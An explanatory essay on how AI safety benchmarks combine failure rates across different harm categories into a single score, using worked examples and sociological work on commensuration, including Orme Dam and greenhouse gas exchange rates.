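# Combining Different AI Harms into a Single Safety Score

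## What goes into a single AI safety score

An AI safety score is a single number or grade that summarises how an AI system responded to many kinds of dangerous or unwanted request. Benchmark organisations publish such scores for chatbots, researchers report them in the bottom row of a table, and a company choosing a model may look at little else. The failures being scored can include an insult, a leaked home address, a well-written scam email and usable weapons advice, which differ in who gets hurt, how badly, and whether anyone can undo the harm. A score puts them all on one scale, a conversion that sociologists call commensuration.

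A tester gives each of two hypothetical models, A and B, 1,000 prompts in each of four categories and counts the unsafe responses.

| Category | Prompts per model | Model A, unsafe | Model B, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1,000 | 40 | 10 |
| Disclosure of personal data | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Help with fraud | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Help with a mass-casualty weapon | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Average failure rate | | 2.0% | 1.0% |

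B looks twice as safe as A on average, even though B helped with the weapon ten times and A never did. A firm that wants a chatbot for its returns desk might reasonably choose B, since its customers are much more likely to encounter insults and leaked data than to ask about nerve agents. A regulator deciding which model the public may use would probably prefer A. The average gives both of them the same ranking because it counts one insult and one instance of weapons help equally.

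### Hazards, harms and failure rates

The tester in the example counted hazards. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a model that answers a dangerous request, while a harm is damage actually done to people, institutions or the environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), gives the engineering definitions and includes a term between the two, "hazardous event", for an event that can cause harm. *Name it to tame it*, an article by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), makes a similar distinction for reporting accidents. It defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" as one that is only potentially harmful. B's ten weapon answers count as hazards because nobody was harmed in the test.

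This limits what anyone can conclude from a score. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe a chatbot benchmark of that name from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics. It has 12 hazard categories with 1,000 prompts in each, and its basic score is the share of responses that violate the benchmark's policy. They write that their list of categories applies to hazardous content in responses and that they did not develop it to assess the risk of actual harm, but a buyer who sees only the grade "Good" does not see that caveat.

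Severity is how bad one instance of a harm is, regardless of how often it occurs. Risk combines severity with probability. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a language model whose completions encode bias against some groups. It rates the severity of this hazard as "critical", because incitement or discrimination may physically or mentally injure several people, and it records the likelihood separately.

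A failure rate, the share of test cases in which a system gives an unsafe response, is neither of these. Model A's 4 percent on insults measures how often it fails on prompts that a tester wrote to provoke insults. Estimating risk from this rate requires at least three more quantities: how often real users send such prompts, how often an unsafe answer leads to damage, and how bad the damage is. A company could estimate from its own logs how often users send prompts that provoke insults. For the weapon, there is hardly any record from which to estimate how often an unsafe answer leads to damage, and the damage is so large that a small error in that estimate could outweigh everything else in the table.

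An AI safety score that combines several failure rates is a composite index, a single number computed from separate indicators. Statisticians have long built such indices to rank countries on qualities such as competitiveness and innovation. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced jointly with the European Commission's research centre, cites a 2006 review that found more than 160 of them. The handbook requires an underlying model that defines the whole and how the parts belong to it. Gross domestic product, for example, adds up cars and haircuts at their relative prices, and economic theory gives reasons for doing so. AI safety scores are at a disadvantage because no market sets the relative prices of harms such as a leaked address and a piece of weapons advice.

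### From prompts to a published grade

Making a safety score takes seven steps: choose the categories, count the failures, rate their severity, normalise, weight, aggregate and publish. (The handbook's sequence for country indices has ten. It gives severity no step of its own and adds statistical checks, among them a test of how far the result moves when the builder changes the weights.)

The choice of categories matters more than it seems to, because an untested category has a weight of zero. Ghosh and colleagues list bias and environmental impact among the hazards that AILuminate leaves out. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for content safety, reports one average over four core risk categories, leaving out spam and flooding on the ground that spam labels are much more ambiguous. That reason is sensible but unrelated to how bad spam is. If the tester of A and B had left out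 weapon prompts, which are awkward to write and handle, B's lead would have grown, with 1.0 percent for B against 2.7 percent for A.

Counting unsafe responses requires a rule for what is unsafe and a judge to apply it. In AILuminate, the judge marks each response as safe or unsafe, without grading how harmful it is. A response that gives a poisoner one useful hint and one that gives a complete method each count as one failure if the judge marks both unsafe.

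A severity rating records how bad a harm is. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a study of how safe chatbots' answers are for real users, rates harm from 1 (negligible) to 7 (catastrophic). Level 4 covers recoverable harm, such as substantial financial strain. Level 7 covers death, permanent disability and complete financial ruin, so anyone who uses the scale treats these three outcomes as equally severe before applying any weights.

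*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, weights the score of each response by the severity of the question. A refusal scores 0. Any other response scores the question's severity level, from 1 to 5, multiplied by a fraction between a quarter and one, which rises with how usable the answer is and how much new knowledge it gives the asker. An answer to a level-5 question with the lowest marks on both counts therefore scores 1.25, more than the most usable and informative answer to a level-1 question, which scores 1.

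Normalisation means rescaling indicators in different units so that they can be combined. The four rates in the example already share a unit, but a shared unit is not always enough. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that 5 percent unsafe responses does not by itself indicate a low or high risk. This benchmark, the forerunner of AILuminate, compared each system with a reference model, which failed 3.0 percent of the prompts on sex-related crimes and 0.3 percent on indiscriminate weapons. A system that fails 3 percent in both categories therefore matches the reference in the first and fails ten times as often in the second.

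That leaves the weights and the rule for putting the parts together. A weight is the factor that sets how much one unit of an indicator adds to the total, and the plainest rule is to add:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, r_i$$

Here $S$ is the score, and because the raw material is failures, a higher $S$ is worse. The index $i$ runs through the categories, of which there are $n$, four in the example. The failure rate in category $i$ is $f_i = u_i / N_i$, the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of prompts. The symbol $r_i$ is that rate after rescaling: $f_i$ itself if the tester leaves the percentages alone, or $f_i$ divided by the rate of a reference model. The weight $w_i$ is zero or more, and the weights usually add up to 1. Severity can come in through $w_i$, as a heavier weight on a graver category, or earlier, if the tester adds up severity points instead of failures. With every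 weight at 1/4 and no rescaling, the formula returns the averages in the table:

$$S_A = \tfrac{1}{4}(4 + 2 + 2 + 0) = 2.0 \qquad S_B = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1.0$$

With equal weights, a model can make up for helping with weapons one percentage point more often by producing insults one point less often. A heavy enough weight on the weapons category would put model A ahead.

*AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), uses a formula of this kind, except that a higher total is better. For each task, it takes a weighted sum of three scores, for avoiding the unsafe outcome, recognising the source of danger and completing the user's legitimate task. The weights add up to 1, and the outcome score has the largest weight because it measures harmful consequences directly. If a score doesn't apply to a task, its weight is set to zero.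 Because usefulness counts towards the total, an agent can recover some of the points it lost on safety by completing the task.

Instead of adding, Vidgen and colleagues gave each system the lowest of its seven category grades, so a good result in one category could not make up for a bad one in another. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a tool for evidence under the European Union's code of practice for AI. The tool combines a model's safety score $s$ and capability measure $c$ by multiplication, as $s^{1-w}(100-c)^{w}$, where the dashboard's user sets $w$. Raising $w$ from 0 to 1 shifts all the weight from safety to lack of capability. A model with a safety score of 90 and a capability of 50 gets 90 at $w = 0$ and about 67 at $w = 0.5$.

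The last step is to decide how much of the calculation to show. Ghosh and colleagues publish an overall grade on a five-level scale from Poor to Excellent, along with a grade for each hazard category. *Yuvion LLM* presents its averages as short summaries for comparing models, to be read together with the separate results.

### Who wants one number, and why

The demand for a single score comes largely from people who have to make yes-or-no decisions. Ghosh and colleagues wanted one top-level grade for nontechnical users deciding whether to release, buy or permit a system. Vidgen and colleagues looked into what their likely users wanted. Firms that build other companies' models into their products want to compare those models and choose one. Standards bodies and regulators also want to compare models, and to make sure that companies evaluate their systems effectively. Developers want models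 that are safer and still useful, and a single score lets them track safety from version to version.

The main argument for giving the public a single score is that it is easy to understand. According to the OECD handbook, people often find one index easier to interpret than many separate indicators. Supporters of indices add that a single summary figure attracts press coverage. Vidgen and colleagues mention the labels that shoppers and parents already use, namely age ratings for films, star ratings for car safety and traffic-light labels on food.

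A stronger argument for a single score than ease of use is that people must choose between systems, and anyone who chooses has weighed the harms, whether or not they wrote the weights down. A buyer who reads the four rates and picks A despite its insults has put a high weight on weapons help, while one who picks B because it fails less often has used equal weights. Delaying the decision carries risks too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

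The OECD handbook describes a dispute between "aggregators", who favor combining indicators into an index, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a well-chosen set of indicators because they regard the weighting in any index as arbitrary. The non-aggregators' concern about arbitrariness is reasonable, but it is hard to calculate any total without weights. Even equal weighting is still weighting, as the handbook notes. A tester who pools all the responses and reports the share that is unsafe weights each category by its number of prompts. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts per category, so each hazard would count for one-twelfth of a pooled score.

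The forerunner's prompts were spread less evenly across harms. Of its 43,090 prompts, 27,250 concerned hate, largely because Vidgen and colleagues filled templates with the names of protected groups, and 2,290 concerned indiscriminate weapons. A pooled failure rate would give hate 63 percent of the weight and weapons 5 percent, based only on how many prompts the templates produced. The lowest-grade rule kept those proportions from affecting the overall grade.

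Publishing the weights at least lets critics challenge them. The OECD handbook roughly agrees, saying that the lack of an objective way to set weights need not invalidate an index, provided the whole process is transparent. This supports publishing the weights more than it supports publishing a single score. The returns desk and the regulator could each choose weights honestly and still rank models A and B in opposite orders, and a single published score can match only one of those rankings.

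## How unlike things are made comparable: the sociology of commensuration

People were combining unlike things into single numbers, and arguing about the results, long before AI safety scores existed. Magazines do this when they rank law schools, dam planners when they value river valleys, and governments when they add up emissions of different greenhouse gases. In 1998 the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens published a general account of the practice, *Commensuration as a Social Process*, because they thought sociology had neglected it. They define commensuration as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. Prices and exam marks are examples of such metrics.

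The returns desk and the regulator disagreed about how much weight to give help with weapons. Espeland and Stevens ask who sets the terms of a comparison and why other people go along with those terms. They don't offer a formula that would settle the disagreement.

### From differences of kind to differences of amount

Commensuration turns qualities into quantities, so that a difference of kind becomes a difference of amount. For example, the magazine U.S. News & World Report ranked American law schools with a single formula, although some schools set out to train lawyers for public service or to admit people whom the profession had shut out. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification*, a published conversation (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), Espeland points out that the formula had no term for those missions, so the schools ranked lower for succeeding at them. The ranking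 turned a difference in purpose between public-service and corporate schools into a difference in rank.

Before doing any arithmetic, the magazine had to decide that these schools were all the same kind of thing, and Espeland regards this choice of categories as fundamental. AI safety testers make a similar choice when they classify both an insult and a nerve-agent recipe as an "unsafe response". Once the two share a category, it makes sense to ask how many insults equal one recipe, which hardly anyone would have thought to ask before.

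Espeland and Stevens also describe commensuration as a way of discarding information and reorganising what is left. Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans who could talk at length about what was special about their schools and were frustrated that outsiders looked only at the rank. In return, the ranking gave outsiders a precise relation between every school and every other. *What Numbers Do*, a foreword on the social effects of numbers, gives the example of a standardised test, which creates an abstract and sometimes fateful tie between people who have never met.

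Commensuration varies in how elaborate, explicit and institutionalised it is. A cost-benefit study of a dam is elaborate because it requires surveys, models and specialists. A tenant who accepts a longer commute for a bigger flat also makes a trade-off, but without a formula and perhaps without noticing. Prices are so institutionalised that few shoppers wonder how they make bread comparable with shoes.

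Espeland and Stevens's distinctions carry over fairly well to AI safety scores. AILuminate uses simple arithmetic to calculate the share of violating responses, while SciHazard uses a more elaborate method, multiplying severity by usefulness. Weights can be explicit, as when they are published, or implicit, as the surplus of hate prompts in AILuminate's forerunner would have been in a pooled score. No AI safety score yet has the standing of a price or an exam mark, so people still argue about the weights. If regulators and insurers come to rely on one score, those arguments may well fade even if no one has resolved them.

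In a second article, *A Sociology of Quantification* (2008), Espeland and Stevens distinguish numbers that mark from numbers that commensurate. The number on a footballer's shirt only marks the player, so number 10 is not twice number 5. A safety scale can shift from the first use to the second. A tester may label questions "level 4" only to group them, but a tester who then multiplies by 4 is claiming that each of those questions is worth four at level 1.

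The 2008 article also sets out five things to examine in any use of numbers: the work of producing them, how people react to being measured, how numbers discipline behaviour, where their authority comes from, and their visual appeal in tables and charts. The law schools provide plenty of evidence on reactions and discipline. Associate deans told Espeland and Sauder of colleagues who had lost their jobs because their numbers were too low. Candidates for a deanship had to explain in interviews what they would do about the ranking or the school's reputation. A school could also fall in the ranking without getting worse, because its rivals had found a way to look better, sometimes by methods its own dean thought inappropriate. An AI developer whose customers compare one published grade would be similarly tempted to work on whatever raises it.

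### Why Espeland and Stevens call it a mode of power

A metric determines which facts count as relevant and gives authority to the people who know how to use it. It can also create new objects, such as the "tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent", which nobody could own or sell until scientists and officials had defined it. For these reasons, Espeland and Stevens treat commensuration as political even where its practitioners present it as technical.

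Much of this power comes from convenience. Sauder recalls, in the conversation with Ossandón and colleagues, that when university staff asked him about rankings, he could have shown them one problem after another with the figures, but nobody wanted that because nothing would have got done. People are busy, so they keep the discussion on the number. Espeland adds that figures look more factual and certain the further they get from the people who produced them. A minister reading a chatbot's grade probably doesn't know how many of its responses were borderline, though someone who labelled them by hand would.

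Goodale (2023), in *Justice in the Vernacular*, discusses the same problem in human rights, taking up the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's argument that indicators depend on an elaborate and largely obscured process of commensuration. This matters because people can't dispute a trade-off they don't know about.

### The dam and the reservation

Espeland developed many of these ideas while studying Orme Dam, which was never built. The U.S. Bureau of Reclamation, a federal water agency, proposed building it where two rivers meet in central Arizona. According to Espeland's *The Struggle for Water*, the dam would have brought water to an arid plain. It would also have destroyed wildlife habitat, flooded archaeological sites and forced the Yavapai off their ancestral home. In *Waters Resist*, Cooper traces the proposal to 1947 and counts forty years of Yavapai resistance.

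The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required the Bureau to produce an environmental impact statement. According to Espeland's *Legally Mediated Identity*, the agency did so by adopting a rational decision framework, a formal method for comparing plans by their effects. The framework divided the Bureau's staff. Older engineers were committed to the dam, while younger employees were committed to "rational choice" and wanted a procedure that could compare any plan with any other. *Bureaucratizing Democracy, Democratizing Bureaucracy* (2018) describes how these employees built the preferences of interest groups into the models used to evaluate the plans.

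A small example with invented numbers shows how such a model generally works. Planners list each plan's effects, score every effect from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), weight the scores and add them up.

| Effect | Weight | Plan with the dam | Plan without the dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water supply | 0.4 | 90 | 70 |
| Flood control | 0.3 | 90 | 70 |
| Cost | 0.2 | 70 | 50 |
| Effect on the Yavapai | 0.1 | 0 | 100 |
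| Total | | 77 | 69 |

The dam scores higher, even though the loss of the reservation takes 10 points off its total. An extra 25 points for water supply would offset that loss. An opponent could ask for more weight on the Yavapai, and moving 0.2 there from water supply reverses the result, with 59 for the dam and 75 for the alternative. But an opponent who argues this way has conceded that enough water would make up for the loss of the land.

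The Yavapai would not concede this, because they did not regard the land as a commodity. Espeland reports that some of them believed the framework misrepresented them. She explains that a law that represents a group's interests may also construct the group that is supposed to hold them. The model had to treat the Yavapai as a party with preferences among plans, much like the farmers who wanted irrigation, and they disputed that description. A better estimate of how much they would suffer could not have answered this objection.

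Espeland and Stevens give such refusals a central place in their theory. In their sense, calling something incommensurable means denying that anyone may express its value in terms of another kind of value. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that refusing to trade some things for money is part of valuing them. On this view, a person who would name a price for a friendship has misunderstood friendship. Philosophers dispute whether any values are incommensurable, but a sociologist can leave that open and ask what people achieve by claiming that they are. They may protect an identity or rule out a trade-off. They also risk planners leaving a loss out of the total because it has no number.

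In this case the refusal was followed by a decision not to build the dam, which *Lessons learned from a small native American community* (Espeland, 2002) calls a great political victory for the residents of Fort McDowell, the Yavapai reservation. But refusal alone does not explain the victory. The attempt to bring rational models into the Bureau had increased the number and range of groups that took part in its decisions, according to *Bureaucratizing Democracy, Democratizing Bureaucracy*. Engineers committed to the dam were unlikely to look for reasons against it, but the younger planners had to include its effects on the Yavapai in the comparison, even if they did so in terms that some Yavapai rejected.

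### An exchange rate for greenhouse gases

Carbon markets are a case in which commensuration largely succeeded. A power station that emits carbon dioxide and a chemical works that emits a refrigerant by-product can trade with each other only if someone has settled how much of one gas equals a tonne of the other. MacKenzie (2009), in *Making things the same*, studies how different gases became commensurable in this way. The conversion uses the global warming potential, which for a gas $x$ over a period of $H$ years is

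$$\mathrm{GWP}_x(H) = \frac{\int_0^H F_x(t)\,dt}{\int_0^H F_{\mathrm{CO_2}}(t)\,dt}$$

where $F_x(t)$ is the extra heat that one kilogram of the gas traps $t$ years after its release. The top line adds up this heat over the whole period, and the bottom line does the same for a kilogram of carbon dioxide. A trader multiplies the tonnes of any gas by its potential and gets tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

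The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published the values, and governments then decided which to use. In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for industrialised countries, they adopted the IPCC's 1995 values calculated over a 100-year period.

| Gas | IPCC 1995, adopted under Kyoto | IPCC 2007 | IPCC 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
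| Carbon dioxide | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Methane | 21 | 25 | 28 |
| Nitrous oxide | 310 | 298 | 265 |
| HFC-23 (trifluoromethane) | 11,700 | 14,800 | 12,400 |

Scientists revised the rates as they learned more, but the treaty fixed the 1995 values for its first round of targets, from 2008 to 2012. A tonne of HFC-23 therefore still counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the market after the IPCC had raised its best estimate by a quarter.

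The choice of 100 years has even larger effects. HFC-23 stays in the atmosphere for 270 years and methane for only about a dozen, according to a Washington Monthly article on the IPCC's 2007 figures. A short period therefore makes methane look worse. In the 1995 figures, a tonne of methane equals 56 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years, 21 over 100 years and 6.5 over 500. Each of these numbers comes from physics, but choosing which one to use requires a government to judge whether to care more about the next two decades or the next five centuries.

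The exchange rate for HFC-23 made some people a great deal of money. The gas is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant, and a factory can destroy it by burning its waste gases at very high temperatures. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn credits for doing this and sell them to companies in richer ones. MacKenzie's *The Political Economy of Carbon Trading*, in the London Review of Books, cites the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change for the British Treasury, as finding that 15 big projects of this kind accounted for almost a third of all the credits in the pipeline. The Ecologist's critical article *Let's stop people scamming billions from the carbon market* puts the cost of destroying the gas in developing countries at $60 million a year for 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 20 cents a tonne.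 If a credit sold for $10, a factory would earn $117,000 for each tonne of HFC-23 it destroyed, at a cost of roughly $2,300.

MacKenzie is fairer to this trade than its critics are. Somebody needed to destroy the gas, and markets normally make the cheapest cuts first. But the credits could make it worth building new HCFC-22 plants or keeping old ones open. HCFC-22 depletes the ozone layer, and tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent don't measure that damage, so the conversion discarded the information a regulator would have needed to see the problem. MacKenzie also mentions anecdotal evidence that some buyers were starting to pay more for credits from renewable energy than for credits from industrial gases, although the two were identical by the official measure.

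Much of the politics lay in details that look tedious. *Pacifying uncooperative carbon* (Liu, 2020) argues that turning a colourless, odourless gas into a tradable object is itself contested work, which research on carbon markets has neglected in favour of social institutions. The London Review of Books essay gives the example of European installations, which could estimate their emissions by multiplying fuel use by either a standard factor or one specific to their own fuel. A plant burning unusually carbon-rich coal could choose the standard factor and understate its emissions by perhaps 2 percent. MacKenzie describes how accountants struggled to agree on how a company should record an emission right in its books.

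According to *The commensurability of carbon* (Dalsgaard, 2013), the most controversial feature of the Kyoto schemes appears to be that carbon could become a universal measure across the environment, the economy and development, which some people regard as morally distinct.

Greenhouse gases are easier to put on a single scale than AI harms, though none of these writers makes that comparison. Every greenhouse gas traps heat, so a global warming potential estimates an effect the gases share. Insults, leaked addresses and weapons advice have no common physical effect, and a benchmark groups them only because its policy forbids them. Even for gases, governments had to choose a time horizon, a choice that science could not settle. A tester who weights AI harms has to make such choices throughout, with no common quantity like trapped heat to start from.

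### Why officials trust numbers

Officials rely on metrics even though metrics leave out so much. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that they do so mostly because their position is weak, rather than because science has taught them to or because they are powerful enough to impose numbers. Officials who lack the trust of the public or of rival institutions cannot simply appeal to their own judgement. They turn to rules of calculation because a rule looks impartial, and following one looks different from exercising personal discretion. In Porter's words, quantification is "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide".

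Porter's evidence comes from comparing professions. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers built dams and levees under attack from railways, power companies and other agencies, including the Bureau of Reclamation, and over several decades it developed increasingly strict rules for calculating costs and benefits. French state engineers also calculated, and were at least as good at mathematics, but they belonged to a secure elite and kept far more discretion over how they used the results. Outside pressure therefore explains the difference better than mathematical skill does. British actuaries of the 1850s, who were well respected, fit the same pattern. When a parliamentary committee wanted fixed rules for judging whether insurance companies were sound, they answered that no rule could replace an expert's judgement.

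Porter did not apply his 1995 argument to AI, but it clearly fits AI developers. A company that assures the public its own model is safe has an interest in the answer, so a published procedure with a fixed rule will persuade more people than the word of its staff. The rule restricts what the company can claim, but it doesn't remove judgement from the process, since somebody had to use judgement to write it.

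Officials may also produce the number after they have made up their minds. Sauder, talking with Ossandón and colleagues, observes that university departments sometimes reach a decision on qualitative grounds and then justify it with figures, because figures "communicate well up the ladder". A reader who sees only the figures can't tell that this has happened.

### What a common measure makes possible

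But distrust is often reasonable, and a rule that limits officials' discretion can protect the public as well as spare the officials criticism. A common measure also lets people compare things they could never inspect themselves. Espeland calls this "governing at a distance," a phrase she borrows from Peter Miller and Nikolas Rose, and citizens and customers can do it as well as governments. Someone applying to law school, for example, cannot visit every campus or ask a professor's friends which schools are good. Applicants had been among the least powerful people involved, but with rankings, their choices affected a school's position and deans had to pay more attention to them. Espeland calls this a weird reversal. A hospital or small firm choosing a chatbot is in much the same position as the applicant.

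The American market in sulphur dioxide permits, which began trading in 1995, shows how a common unit can make special treatment visible. According to the London Review of Books essay, Congress aimed to cut power stations' emissions by ten million tons a year, or about half. Lobbyists then won exceptions, including one for brown coal from North Dakota, whose senator chaired the relevant committee. Together, the exceptions resulted in about 10 percent too many permits. Because every favour came in the same unit, officials could add them up, and a clause inserted early in the drafting let the Environmental Protection Agency cut everyone's allocation by roughly a tenth to get back to the target. The industry had predicted a cost of $10 billion a year, but the actual cost was around $1 billion. Trading reduced costs by about half, and cheaper equipment and rail freight accounted for much of the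 remaining saving.

Harms were easier to add up in this market than in a safety score, since a ton of sulphur dioxide from one chimney is the same substance as a ton from another. Still, the arithmetic turned many separate concessions into one figure that anybody could compare with the promise. Published weights can do something similar for AI harms. If a benchmark counts a leaked home address as a tenth of a fraud, people who have had to move house because of a stalker can say that the weight is wrong and by how much. If an expert panel announces only a verdict of "acceptable", they have nothing so definite to dispute.

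However, critics who argue for a different weight accept that some weight is right, as an opponent of Orme Dam would have done by asking for more points for the reservation. Espeland suggests that managers ask what important things are not being measured, and people affected by an AI system can ask the same of whoever publishes its score. They are more likely to get an answer if, like the Yavapai, they can also make trouble outside the procedure.

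## Counting failures and rating their severity

Publishing the weights gives critics specific numbers to dispute. But testers usually settle much of the weighting before they write any weights down, when they decide what counts as one failure, how many categories to sort failures into, and whether a severe failure counts for more than a minor one.

### From a response to a count

A tester who has a policy and a judge (a person or another language model) still has to choose how to count failures. Language models often answer the same prompt differently each time, so the result depends on whether the tester asks once, or asks ten times and fails the model on that prompt if any answer is unsafe. If a model answers unsafely 2 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, it fails 2 percent of prompts under the first rule and about 18 percent under the second.

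Judges' mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model gives 10 unsafe responses in 1,000, and the judge catches 9 of them but also flags 2 percent of the safe ones. The false alarms add about 20, so the tester reports about 29 failures, nearly three times the true number.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* to see how testers handle such choices. They searched preprints and the main machine-learning, language-processing and fairness conferences for papers with safety keywords in the title or abstract, and kept those that introduced a safety benchmark. They then coded the benchmarks in batches, with one author coding each benchmark and another checking the result. They found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure. This method works well for finding the range of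 practices in a field but less well for estimating exact percentages, and they ask readers to treat their counts as indicative.

In 166 of the 210 benchmarks, or 79 percent, the main or only measure is the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or an AI usage policy. The other 22 rely on the authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Counting a usage policy as a principled justification is fairly generous, because companies write these policies to say what they forbid, not to measure how bad each forbidden thing is.

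Pass-or-fail questions are easy to put to a judge, and the failure rate loses little information if every failure in a category is about equally bad. It loses more when the tester pools categories whose failures differ greatly in severity. A yes-or-no label can also hide disagreement about values. Yu and colleagues cite research in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and they warn that majority voting can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm.

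### Splitting a category changes its weight

Many testers average over categories with equal weights because they don't want to say which harm is worse. But splitting one harm into two categories then doubles its weight relative to every other harm. If a tester starts with $n$ categories and splits one into $k$, that harm's share of the total weight goes from $1/n$ to $k/(n-1+k)$.

The two hypothetical models from the start show how much this can matter. Model A failed on 4 percent of insult prompts, 2 percent of personal data prompts, 2 percent of fraud prompts and no weapons prompts, while model B failed on 1 percent of each. Suppose each part of a split category has the same failure rate as the original category.

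| Categories | Weight on weapons | Model A, average failure rate | Model B, average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 25% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Insults split into two | 20% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Weapons split into two | 40% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Weapons split into six | 67% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

In the last row, A becomes the safer model, although neither model's answers have changed. A weapons specialist could defend the six categories in good faith, separating nerve agents, toxins, viruses, bacteria, radiological devices and nuclear devices, just as a specialist in online abuse could defend separate categories for insults to individuals and insults to groups.

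Testers have to choose how many categories to use, because the responses don't determine the right number. Yu and colleagues point out that prompts under one label, "violent wrongdoing", fall into groups as different as planning an operation and role-playing a story. A tester could split these into two categories or leave them as one. To keep the split from changing the total, the tester can fix a weight for the parent category first and divide it among the parts. But that requires deciding how much violent wrongdoing should count, a decision that equal weights seemed to avoid.

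### From failure rates to exposure

Testers can also correct a failure rate for how often real users ask for the thing in question. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues propose a rough way to do so:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark whose categories follow regulations and company policies. The prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. The product estimates the share of all user messages that ask for a certain kind of harmful content and get an answer. The figures for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, are as follows.

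| Category | Prompts not refused | Share of real messages | Harmful answers per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

(The table in the paper's main text swaps some of the figures for violence and sexual content. Those above follow the appendix and fit the formula.)

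The model refuses 85 percent of the violence prompts and 81 percent of the sexual ones, so its scores in the two categories are similar. But users would encounter harmful sexual content nearly ten times as often as harmful violent content. Almost all of that gap comes from prevalence, because users ask for sexual content about 7.5 times as often, while the model fails on those requests only about 1.3 times as often.

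Yu and colleagues write that the correction preserves the ranking of models. This is true within one category, because the correction multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but the ranking can change when categories are added together. In their figures, Claude 3 Opus fails an average of 14.9 percent of prompts across the four categories, compared with 17.1 percent for the smaller Llama 3 model. But the calibrated frequencies add up to about 20 harmful answers per thousand messages for Opus and about 14 for Llama, because Opus refuses fewer of the sexual prompts and sexual requests make up most of the harmful traffic.

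The estimates depend on strong assumptions. The formula treats every response that isn't a refusal as harmful, and it assumes that a model fails on ordinary users' requests as often as on a benchmark's prompts. WildChat's users may also differ from other users, and the paper acknowledges that its sample is biased. The calculation is still good enough for its purpose, which is to show that even crude prevalence figures can change how a score looks.

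The calculation measures exposure, which still isn't risk. A thousand explicit stories score a thousand times as high as one answer that encourages self-harm. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying by severity as well, and they try this for copyright violations, measuring severity in dollars.

They also apply it to chatbots' answers to American teenagers in distress, without measuring the harm in money. They combine the severity of a scenario with how far the answer falls short of competent care, how common the problem is, and how many teenagers they assume use each product. In scenarios about suicide attempts that result in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol has about 14 times the estimated burden of Claude Sonnet 5, although 12.5 percent of each model's answers fall below the standard. The gap comes from their assumption that ChatGPT has 59 percent of these users and Claude 3 percent. The total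 burden would help a public health official decide which company to call first, but it could badly mislead a parent choosing between the two products.

### The severity scale of the MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, unlike a benchmark, rates reports of real events from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can submit to. The tracker's main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, gives a total of 1,600 classified incidents.

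The current scale has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. Ten of the categories derive from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They include physical harm, financial loss, privacy infringement and harm to democratic norms. The builders later added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or can find out) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The site's page for browsing single incidents still describes ten categories. In an average that weights all categories equally, moving to the new version would cut the weight of physical harm from a tenth to a thirteenth.

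A language model rates the severity of harms. In the ten-category version, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), a first call to the model summarises the reports and lists the harms, and a second call rates each one. The second call receives only the structured list, because Mylius found that commentary in the news reports contributed to misclassifications. His spot checks suggested that the severity rating was one or two points away from the one a human would give in around 20 percent of incidents.

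It is unclear how good the ratings are now. The *Harm Taxonomy* page claims that the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but outsiders can't check this until a forthcoming article appears. The tracker's main page says that a systematic validation study "has not yet been completed". *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a similar pipeline and compares a language model with human raters on only two topics, with three or four model-human pairs for each. It calls this a sanity check because so few pairs could not establish that the model was as good as a person.

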